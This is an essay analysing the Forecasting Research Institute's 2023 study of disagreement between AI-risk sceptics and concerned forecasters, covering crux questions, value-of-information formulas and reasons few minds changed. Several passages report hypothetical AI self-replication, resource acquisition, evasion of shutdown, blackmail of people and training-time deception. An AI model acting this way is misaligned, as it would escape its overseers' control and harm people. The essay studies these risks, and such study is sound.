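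For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their forecast of catastrophe if it did. FRI used these numbers and each participant's current forecast to calculate the forecast if the crux did not happen. To be consistent, the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the current forecast. For example, suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, gives a crux a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. Their forecast if it doesn't happen must be about 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

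### Forecasts before and after

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group as a whole did not move clearly in either direction.

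Much of even this modest narrowing was due to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond to it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited these policy responses. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, one moved some probability to an AI takeover that would fall short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news without the discussions, so these explanations are the main evidence about what caused the changes, and they suggest that the discussions accounted for little of them.

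Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collects the views of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Scholars who run a study together get new data from it, but FRI's participants had only arguments and one another's forecasts, because the events they were discussing were years away.

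Other forecasts from the study show more agreement about whether AI would do great harm than about when. FRI asked for the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. For the period before 2100, however, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. For the following century they were 3% and 12%, and for the rest of the millennium 1% and 20%. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

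Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. But the sceptics' median probability that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed was 20.4%, against 4% for the concerned group. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The two sides in the dispute over the pace of military AI likewise agree that powerful AI is coming but disagree about how soon it will be widely used and change the world.

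The groups were closer, but still far apart, when disaster was defined less extremely. The sceptics' median forecast was 1%, and the other group's 32%, for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The sceptics' belief that killing the last survivors would be very hard therefore explains part of the original difference, but not most of it in percentage points.

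### Measuring how much an answer would change a forecast

FRI compared cruxes by their value of information (VOI), which describes how much learning the answer to a crux should change one person's forecast. VOI accounts for both how far an event would move the person's forecast and how likely that person thinks the event is, because an event that would double a forecast matters little if it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

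Write *p* for the person's present forecast of catastrophe and *c* for the probability of the crux. Let *p*₁ be the forecast if the crux happens and *p*₀ the forecast if it doesn't. Then

VOI = *c* · D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) · D(*p*₀, *p*),

where D measures the distance between a new forecast *q* and the old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The logarithms are to base 10. D comes from logarithmic scoring, an alternative to the Brier score. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If *q* is the right probability, D is the average improvement in score when a forecaster switches from *p* to *q*. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their participants gave very low forecasts, and because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than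 one from 15% to 18%.

For the participant at 25% in the earlier example, the calculation goes as follows.

- If the crux happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and D(0.062, 0.25) is about 0.0536.
- If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%, and D(0.297, 0.25) is about 0.0025.
- VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

This VOI is hard to interpret without comparing it to the maximum possible. The most informative question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, taking the forecast to either 100% or 0%. For someone at 25%, that question has a VOI of about 0.244, so the crux in the example provides about 5.2% of the maximum. This was typical of the best questions that FRI found. Across participants' own most informative questions, the median share of the maximum was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

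The sceptics' larger percentage is a share of a much smaller maximum. Someone at 0.1% is already almost certain of the answer, so even the perfect question has a VOI of only 0.0034, about a seventieth of the maximum for someone at 25%. To be consistent, a person at 0.1% also cannot put the chance of later becoming worried enough to forecast above 1% at more than 10%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

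### Why opponents need to disagree about the crux

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer together, since both might shift in the same direction by the same amount. FRI therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much learning the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's views.

Call their present forecasts *a* and *b*. VOD measures the gap between them by adding the distances in both directions, G(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). If *a*₁ and *b*₁ are their forecasts when the crux happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ when it doesn't, then

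VOD = G(*a*, *b*) − [*w* · G(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *w*) · G(*a*₀, *b*₀)].

The two people may give the crux different probabilities, so the formula uses a compromise probability, *w*. To calculate it, FRI converted each probability to odds, multiplied the two, took the square root and converted the result back to a probability. FRI called a question a convergent crux if its VOD was positive, meaning that the pair should disagree less once the answer is known, and a divergent crux if its VOD was negative, meaning that they should disagree more.

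Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect convergent crux with two imaginary forecasters, Alice, who starts at 1%, and Bob, who starts at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the boom happened would remove almost all of their disagreement, so the question provides 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

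The example works only because Alice and Bob disagree so much about the boom. If two people give a crux the same probability, neither can expect its answer to reduce the gap between their forecasts. The proof takes a few lines. Let both give the crux the probability *c*. Each person's conditional forecasts must average back to that person's present forecast:

*a* = *c* · *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) · *a*₀

*b* = *c* · *b*₁ + (1 − *c*) · *b*₀

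Subtracting the second line from the first gives

*a* − *b* = *c* · (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *c*) · (*a*₀ − *b*₀).

The present difference is therefore the average of the two possible future differences. The size of an average can never exceed the average of the sizes, because positive and negative terms partly cancel in the former and not in the latter. Hence

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *c* · |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + (1 − *c*) · |*a*₀ − *b*₀|.

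The right-hand side is the gap that both people expect after the crux resolves, and it is at least as large as their current gap. The two sides are equal if the same person's forecast stays higher however the crux resolves, and the expected gap is larger if the crux could reverse which forecast is higher. The same limit applies to VOD's logarithmic gap, because D is jointly convex in the two forecasts.

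A crux can bring two forecasters closer together if it happens and still leave their expected disagreement unchanged. Two of the study's own illustrations show this if we treat them as forecasts about a single crux, which both participants give a 20% chance of happening. The concerned participant, at 25%, would move to 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. The sceptic, at 1%, would move to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 2.8 in the first case and grow to 29.3 in the second. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as before.

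The limit applies to expectations, so a particular outcome can still bring two people closer together. By the same argument, if two people agree on the probability of every combination of answers to several cruxes, the whole set cannot be expected to narrow their gap. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, it argued informally for a related point, that no single question was likely to reduce a large disagreement much, because if such a question existed, the two people would already disagree less.

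To see how much a disagreement about the crux can achieve, suppose that A always has the higher forecast, A gives the crux probability *c*ᴀ and B gives it *c*ʙ. Using the compromise probability *w*, the expected narrowing in percentage points is

(*c*ᴀ − *w*) · (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*w* − *c*ʙ) · (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

In each product, the left bracket is the disagreement about the crux, and the right bracket is how far its answer would move either the worried person or the sceptic. A large disagreement about the crux has no effect on the gap if neither person would move. When the worried person thinks the crux is more likely than the sceptic does, the gap narrows only if the event would be bad news, and it widens if the worried person would find the event reassuring.

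### The question that did best

The strongest convergent crux concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could acquire resources, devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, and avoid being shut down while operating "in the wild".

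Pairing each of the 11 sceptics with each of the 11 concerned participants gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other crux resolving by 2030, counting its quick and in-depth versions together. The next-best crux ranked first for only seven pairs.

FRI used a pair with the median result, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, to show the size of the effect.

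| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI's compromise between 15% and 31.5% is 22.17%. At that value, the crux would reduce the logarithmic gap by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points. Weighting the two gaps in the last column directly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of just over one point. On either calculation, resolving the best question from eight weeks of work would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement.

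Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow. Using Yael's own forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap remains 22.7 points. Using Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9, because Blake thinks a reassuring answer, which would bring Yael's estimate down, is more likely than Yael does. Blake would hardly move whatever the answer, so any narrowing would come mostly from Yael.

A question can resolve more of a disagreement when the two participants are further apart on the crux, as another pair shows. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave a 55% chance that METR would find the abilities, while Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, gave it 1%. Riley's forecast would differ by about 11 points between the good and bad outcomes, the same as Yael's. But Riley and Flint were 54 points apart on the crux, compared with 16.5 for Yael's pair, and the question would resolve 23% of their disagreement by the logarithmic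 measure.

The median sceptic put the probability of a positive finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, a large change for someone unconvinced by the theoretical arguments. But the sceptics thought such a finding so unlikely that it added little to the expected narrowing of the disagreement. Most of the expected narrowing came from the other outcome, years of AI progress without such a finding, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 22.8%.

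Participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, need not harm anyone, and might frighten people into building better safeguards. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to detect the danger in time. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Learning the answer would therefore widen the disagreement within a few pairs and make no difference to many others.

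As of 2026, the question is still open. The answer will be positive if METR or a similar body concludes that leading models have all three abilities outside a test, which can happen at any time. An incident in which a model gets past its restrictions is evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. A negative answer can come only at the end of 2030, so most of the convergence that the study projected cannot have happened yet. Until then, any evidence that makes a positive finding look more likely should move Blake and Yael towards the 30-point gap instead of the 19-point one.

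Evaluators may also disagree about whether a model has met the conditions. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, apparently about this question, thought one condition was far harder than the others. Because leading models run on specialised hardware and server arrangements, the reader judged that meeting this condition would take a team of human engineers. If the hardest condition decides the result, a negative answer in 2030 might be weaker evidence about how dangerous models are than the concerned participants assumed when they said it would reassure them.

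### Questions that mattered less than expected

Six questions, several on popular topics, had no value of information for the median member of either group, which made them useless as cruxes. Four were about whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI would write published review articles and top-ranking phone apps on its own, whether AI would become a partisan issue in the United States, and whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed. The other two were about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. One was whether examples of it in AI models would be published, and the other was whether a panel of scientists from other fields would accept the idea.

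The question about required testing shows that disagreement alone doesn't make a question useful for settling the main dispute. The concerned group's median probability that the rule would come in was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%, one of the widest differences in the study. But the median participant in each group would keep the same forecast of catastrophe whether or not it did.

The growth question failed because too few people would change their minds in the same direction. It asked whether growth in world output would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the ranges did not overlap. For the concerned group it was the most informative question, at 8.93% of the maximum. Growth that fast is close to the boom that Alice and Bob disagreed about, but for real pairs the question tended to widen the disagreement. Of the 22 participants,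 ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no connection. Some took it as a sign that people could control very capable AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Some questions may have scored poorly because of their wording. Both groups treated instrumental convergence as important in discussion, and the METR question, which tests for closely related behaviour, did well. One participant said that forecasts about published examples depended almost entirely on who would judge what counted. Participants had only ten minutes for each of these questions, so a zero may mean that they saw no obvious connection in that time.

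The most informative questions differed by group. The table gives the median share of the maximum VOI for some of the highest-ranking questions that resolve by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
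| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 0.01% | 1.51% |

The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The sceptics cared more about whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would actually seize power. Each group's top question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably assumed that if such careful people had changed their views by 2030, important new evidence must have persuaded them, rather than planning to copy them.

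The question about alignment researchers was the strongest divergent crux. FRI illustrated it with Riley, whose forecast was 30%, and a sceptic called Claire, whose forecast was 0.0000001%. Riley gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and Claire gave 1%. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't change either way. The most likely outcome, by both their estimates, was therefore that Riley would become more worried. FRI calculated that the gap between them would widen by about 10%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not have changed their forecasts.

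The war question is the closest in the table to defence policy. The median concerned participant gave a declared war among the United States, China, Russia and the EU an 11.5% chance of starting by 2030, and said it would raise their forecast of AI catastrophe to 40%. The sceptics gave such a war a 2% chance. A separate question about Taiwan and China had almost no informational value for either group, although both put the probability of the event at 25% or more. FRI designed its questions to explain forecasts of catastrophe, so these results do not show which events would settle an argument about military power.

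Because VOI weighs each event by its probability, some events that would change forecasts dramatically rank low. The median sceptic saw only a 0.4% chance that AI would independently change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election by 2030, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 1.5% if it did. The concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 2% if there were a theoretical solution to alignment, but the group gave that only a 5% chance. FRI called such events red flags and green flags. A government that wants early warning may care more about them than about the events with the highest VOI, since it can prepare a response to an event even if it thinks the event is unlikely.

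### How reliable the conditional forecasts were

All these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. There is little evidence that people can predict this, and the study gives some reasons to doubt it. FRI asked twice about a pair of disasters in which AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast of catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants plainly disagreed about what such a disaster would imply, and probably had not settled their own views.

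The concerned group's median probability of a positive finding on the METR question also changed, from 40% in the quick version to 25% in the in-depth version, which was worded only slightly differently. The expected narrowing depends on how much the groups disagree about the crux, so a change of this size can matter as much as the choice of question. With so few participants, FRI could not reliably separate many of the cruxes from one another, though the concerned group's top five still ranked high when FRI tested whether the rankings could be due to chance.

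Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. But when policymakers began to take AI risk more seriously during the study, several of these participants lowered their forecasts substantially for that reason. If they misjudged their reaction to something that happened within weeks, there is some reason to doubt their stated reactions to events in 2030. VOI and VOD values would then be more precise than the guesses they are based on.

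FRI's questions were also ambiguous. "Your forecast if the US passes an AI law" could mean the effect of the law with everything else held constant, or the forecast in a world where events had led to the law passing. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered in the second sense. The results can therefore help predict how people's opinions will change but, like other conditional forecasts, can't show which policies would make AI safer.

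FRI never asked how participants would react to several cruxes together. A finding by METR would make it more likely that AI could also write and deploy better AI, so the effects of the two on forecasts cannot simply be added. Several events might change forecasts much more than any single one, or add little if they all provide the same evidence. All the events up to 2030 could therefore have a larger combined effect than the small one found for the best single question.

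Better questions might still exist, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has looked for them in other ways. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, began with structured interviews of 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. These produced 75 questions, each with an estimate of its value of information (VOI) for extinction from AI by 2100. Such interviews can find questions that are informative to the people who suggest them. Whether a question would also bring two opponents together depends on how likely the other side thinks the event is, which a single interview can't show. For future adversarial collaborations, FRI suggested trying fewer participants who work well together, meetings in person, more time, and research staff to support the participants.

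## Why so few people changed their minds

FRI designed the 2023 study both to narrow the disagreement over AI risk and to explain it. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The first was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but the weak results of even the best cruxes count against it. The other three were that the groups had not properly engaged with each other's arguments, that they had different longer-term expectations, and that they disagreed about matters more basic than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues also raised the possibility that people believe what their peers believe, or what they have some motive to believe. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. More discussion might clear up a misunderstanding, for example, but it would do little to resolve a disagreement about how history works.

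### Too little engagement or understanding

The complaints about the XPT suggested that many sceptics had never absorbed the case for AI risk. A survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some independent support. Of the 111 respondents, who all had graduate training or work experience in machine learning, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem. The respondents who worried least about catastrophe also knew the fewest of these concepts.

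Ignorance may make people complacent about AI, but people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single AI safety fellowship. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning, so if ignorance distorts people's estimates, it may do so on both sides.

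FRI's sceptics had read and discussed the arguments at length, yet as a group they barely changed their views. At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own position with those its opponents gave for it. The lists largely matched. Both groups said, for instance, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and believed theoretical arguments deserved little weight without real examples. Both also said that the concerned group saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and thought competition would make AI developers careless.

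The lists differ in two important places, however. The concerned participants said that humanity would survive only if many things went right, but FRI's list of the arguments sceptics gave on their behalf doesn't include this. The concerned participants' list of sceptical arguments, in turn, leaves out the sceptics' claim that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, though at least two concerned participants mentioned elsewhere in the survey that bringing AI into the economy would cause delays. The sceptics also credited their opponents with arguing that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely, an argument the concerned participants rarely made.

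Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a harder test, the ideological Turing test, in which each side writes as if it held the other's view and judges try to tell the imitations from the real thing. If a sceptic passed it and still answered 0.1%, that would be much better evidence that misunderstanding was not the problem.

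### Different expectations about the long run

The groups' forecasts were much more alike over longer periods. Both expected powerful AI by 2100 and gave similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years, but their estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force in events differed by about four centuries. This suggests that the groups agreed about much of what AI would eventually do but disagreed about how long it would take.

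FRI interviewed three sceptics afterwards to find out why they expected centuries to pass between the arrival of powerful AI and its dominance. From these calls and the written rationales, Rosenberg and colleagues drew several reasons:

- AI could master 95% of cognitive tasks and still leave many important ones to people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations.
- Physical skill may come much later than reasoning, and an AI would need it to control resources.
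- Developers may run out of useful training data. Two sceptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory experience as humans do.
- Societies may decline to deploy powerful AI widely, because of its cost or by choice.

Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development once it could do research. They also said it would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or by paying, persuading or blackmailing people. The arguments over military AI are similar, with one side emphasising how long institutions take to adopt a technology and the other expecting automated research to shorten that time.

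Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the 11 sceptics answered that AI would never displace humans in this way. The thousand-year figures also combine extinction with lesser harms, such as a severe fall in human well-being, so two people could give similar totals while fearing different things. The groups were furthest apart in FRI's separate forecasts for extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
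|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI kills everyone unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to kill everyone | 0.5% | 0.03% | about 17 |

The two groups disagreed much more about what AI would do by itself than about what people would do with it. The sceptics' median probability of a severe fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI was 4%, higher than the other group's 2%.

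These ratios reflect a disagreement about what goals advanced AI would have. Sceptics argued that few of the vast number of goals an AI could have would require killing people, and that a system trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. They added that deception and violence are inefficient ways to get things done. Concerned participants answered that resources help with almost any goal, and that people would be an obstacle. They also argued that a system could learn to imitate humans in training without sharing their values, and then act differently in a new situation.

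The military dispute may be somewhat easier to narrow than the one FRI studied, because defence analysts and AI-risk researchers can discuss how quickly armed forces will adopt AI without first agreeing on whether an AI would turn against its owners. They would still disagree about timing, and forecasts of when something will happen do not explain why one person expects decades and another centuries.

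### Slow history and long chains of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to beliefs that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after existing for hundreds of thousands of years or that it would survive alongside something smarter than itself.

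Sceptical and concerned participants also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps. One sceptic, called Blake in the study, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", and compared the worry about AI to the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Concerned participants thought that theory was the best guide available because past cases were a poor guide to something unprecedented.

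Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the two sides reach such different numbers. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people tend to list what must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose advanced AI's arrival could go badly in four independent ways, each with a 30% chance. The risk of extinction is then about 0.8% if all four must happen, but about 76% if any one is enough.

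- If all four must happen to cause a catastrophe, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.
- If any one of them is enough, its probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

Two people could agree on all four probabilities in this invented example and still end up 75 points apart, because they disagree about how the dangers combine. Discussing the probabilities more carefully would not help. The groups also conveyed each other's arguments on this point unevenly. The concerned participants reported the sceptics' claim that extinction needs many things to go wrong, but FRI's list of the sceptics' summaries leaves out the opposing claim that survival needs many things to go right.

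People's general outlook can even change how they interpret a forecasting question. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of FRI's report, gave the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a trivial case that barely meets the question's criteria. They will then give very different conditional forecasts, even if they would react identically to any actual event. More detailed criteria would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

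Differences in worldview fit much of what happened, but they are the hardest explanation to test. FRI inferred the worldviews from what participants said while arguing about AI, so it has not shown that these attitudes existed beforehand and caused the disagreement. Researchers could check whether the same people divide in the same way over an unrelated subject where theory and precedent conflict. In the XPT, experts gave higher extinction estimates than superforecasters for every danger, which hints at such a pattern, but the tournament recruited different experts for different subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question. They wondered whether personality played a part but did not measure it.

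### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) helps show why different starting points matter so much. If two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any private information, they cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for an event, even if they have seen entirely different evidence. The theorem requires that both update their probabilities correctly and that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

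The proof is short. Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and each person knows which cell the true state is in but not which state it is. Let *M* be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both people. Whatever is common knowledge holds everywhere in *M*. So if it is common knowledge that the first person gives event *E* the probability *a*, that person would answer *a* in every one of their cells inside *M*. Adding up those cells gives

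P(*E* and *M*) = *a* · P(*M*).

The same reasoning for the second person, who answers *b*, gives

P(*E* and *M*) = *b* · P(*M*).

Both equations use the same prior, P, so *a* must equal *b*.

In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people will reach agreement if they take turns announcing their probabilities and each updates on what the other has announced. This takes finitely many rounds, provided that each has only finitely many possible pieces of information. They don't need to explain their reasons, because the announcements themselves are evidence. A high probability from a competent person suggests that the person has seen something alarming.

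FRI's participants spent eight weeks discussing one another's forecasts, so each side knew roughly what the other believed. The assumption that most clearly failed was that the groups shared a common prior. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups started with different priors and then received little new evidence from reading and discussion. A second assumption, that each group trusted the other's reasoning enough to treat its forecasts as evidence, also failed. A sceptic who thinks that a forecast of 25% comes from a faulty argument learns nothing from hearing it.

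Two people with different priors can continue to disagree even when they interpret new evidence identically. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it weren't. If a sceptic gives the event a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and a concerned person gives it 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the concerned person's odds are 333 times the sceptic's. If both accept the same likelihood ratio for new evidence, they multiply their odds by the same amount, so the concerned person's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's.

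| Evidence, by likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 points |
| Reassuring (1/10) | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 points |
| Alarming (10) | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 points |
| Overwhelming (100,000) | 99.0% | 99.997% | 1.0 point |

A moderately alarming discovery would therefore triple the gap in percentage points, even though both people had updated on it correctly. Overwhelming evidence would bring their estimates together, but eight weeks of conversation could not provide it. The participants were also further apart than the two people in this example, because they disagreed about what some evidence would mean. For instance, they disagreed about whether the likelihood ratio for very fast economic growth was above or below one.

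Theorists disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Some hold that two rational people can differ only if they have different information, in which case at least one side in FRI's study had made a mistake. Others think that evidence never fully determines which priors a person should start with. Aumann's theorem doesn't settle this question or show which side, if either, was mistaken.

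### Whose change of mind would count

The study's clearest evidence of social influence on belief is that each group's top crux for 2030 was whether people it already trusted, superforecasters or alignment researchers, would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may defer to their social or intellectual peers (normative influence), or they may reason that if careful people have changed their minds by 2030, surprising new evidence must have appeared (informational influence). The researchers think the second is more likely, but they did not test it.

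A sceptic called Gus said that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that his reaction would depend on why they had changed their minds. This suggests he doubted their judgement. But group loyalty can affect whom people trust. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate at all if the alignment researchers had halved theirs, while the concerned group would have changed its estimates a little if superforecasters had become more worried.

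An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could show participants a new piece of evidence, record their forecasts, and then tell them that the same evidence had changed their peers' minds. If peers matter only as a sign that evidence exists, this news should have little further effect. If people defer to their peers, their forecasts should shift again. The result would help anyone designing a similar exercise on military AI. Under either reading, a retired admiral who changed his mind might influence other officers far more than a better argument from an AI laboratory would.

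Motivated reasoning is a stronger charge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, in their 2025 article on the XPT, suggested that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. People who have built careers on the danger from AI, or reputations on cool-headed forecasting, have something to lose by changing sides. The 2023 results fit this explanation only loosely. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, one of them by half, which people determined to defend a position would not do. However, three of the six said they did so because of new policy responses to AI, a reason that doesn't require them to admit they had been wrong. Motivated reasoning could also affect both groups equally, so finding it would not show whose forecast is better.

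### Where views moved or opponents found common ground

People do change their minds about AI risk in other settings. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a 13-minute talk, he spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin, then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

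| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is weak evidence about persuasion in general. One of the two researchers was the speaker, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The "20%" of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. Still, the pattern suggests a simple possible explanation for FRI's result. An argument can change someone's estimate the first time they hear it, but people who already know it have usually taken it into account. All of FRI's 2023 sceptics had been through months of argument in the XPT, and the concerned participants included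 professional researchers on the subject.

The Harvard audience also shows that discussion can change people's estimates without bringing them into agreement. Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship to people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar gave higher estimates than the more familiar, so an hour of discussion had created a new disagreement. A sceptical speaker might well have moved the less familiar people's estimates the other way.

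Scientists have had more success in reconciling opponents when they could run a test. In the 1980s the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham had contradictory results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. They compared procedures and designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. They found that much of the conflict came from the instructions. Latham had told people why their assigned goals were worthwhile, whereas Erez had only told them what the goals were.

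Kahneman settled a later dispute in a similar way. He and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher, found no such limit in 2021. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the 2021 data with Mellers as arbiter, and in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) they concluded that happiness levels off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. Kahneman's original questions detected unhappiness well but distinguished poorly between degrees of happiness.

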